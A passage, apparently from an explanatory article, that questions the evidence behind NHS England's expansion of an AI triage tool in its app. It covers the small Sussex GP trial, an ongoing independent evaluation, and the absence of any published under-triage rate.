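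The published evidence comes from a trial at one GP practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients. The number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%, and patient satisfaction held steady. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* points out that NHS England had not said how many patients used the tool, whether requests had simply moved from the phone to the app, or whether the practice had less work overall. The article also quotes Tim Horton of the Health Foundation, a think tank, who warned of piecemeal adoption without a long-term strategy for AI and its safeguards. In the foundation's survey, 49% of people were willing to use the tool.

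A shorter phone queue is also no evidence of safe triage, and the trial was probably too small to provide any. If all 23,000 patients had used the tool once and it had dangerously under-triaged one in 10,000, about two such cases would be expected, and the practice might have noticed neither.

In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) set out an independent nine-month evaluation, now under way, of AI triage in general practice and its planned use in the app. They describe the evidence on AI at patients' first contact with the health service as limited and often about expected rather than demonstrated benefits. They also find it unclear how providers, developers and regulators would share responsibility if AI made the final decision. At present, a person reviews that decision.

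Shaw and colleagues expect to finish at the end of January 2027, about halfway through the app's first year of expansion. They will rely largely on interviews, workshops and existing research, so they can explain how staff and patients use such tools and recommend ways to monitor the tools, but their study is not designed to count missed emergencies.

NHS England could count the tool's mistakes itself. It knows who is using the app and, with suitable permission, could match each triage decision to hospital visits over the following day, as Sexton and colleagues did for telephone calls. The same technology programme includes a Single Patient Record, which should make that matching easier and could give the tool access to details of repeated recent GP visits, like William Mead's. NHS England does not appear to have published a plan to report the tool's under-triage rate, or any further results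 from the Sussex trial.
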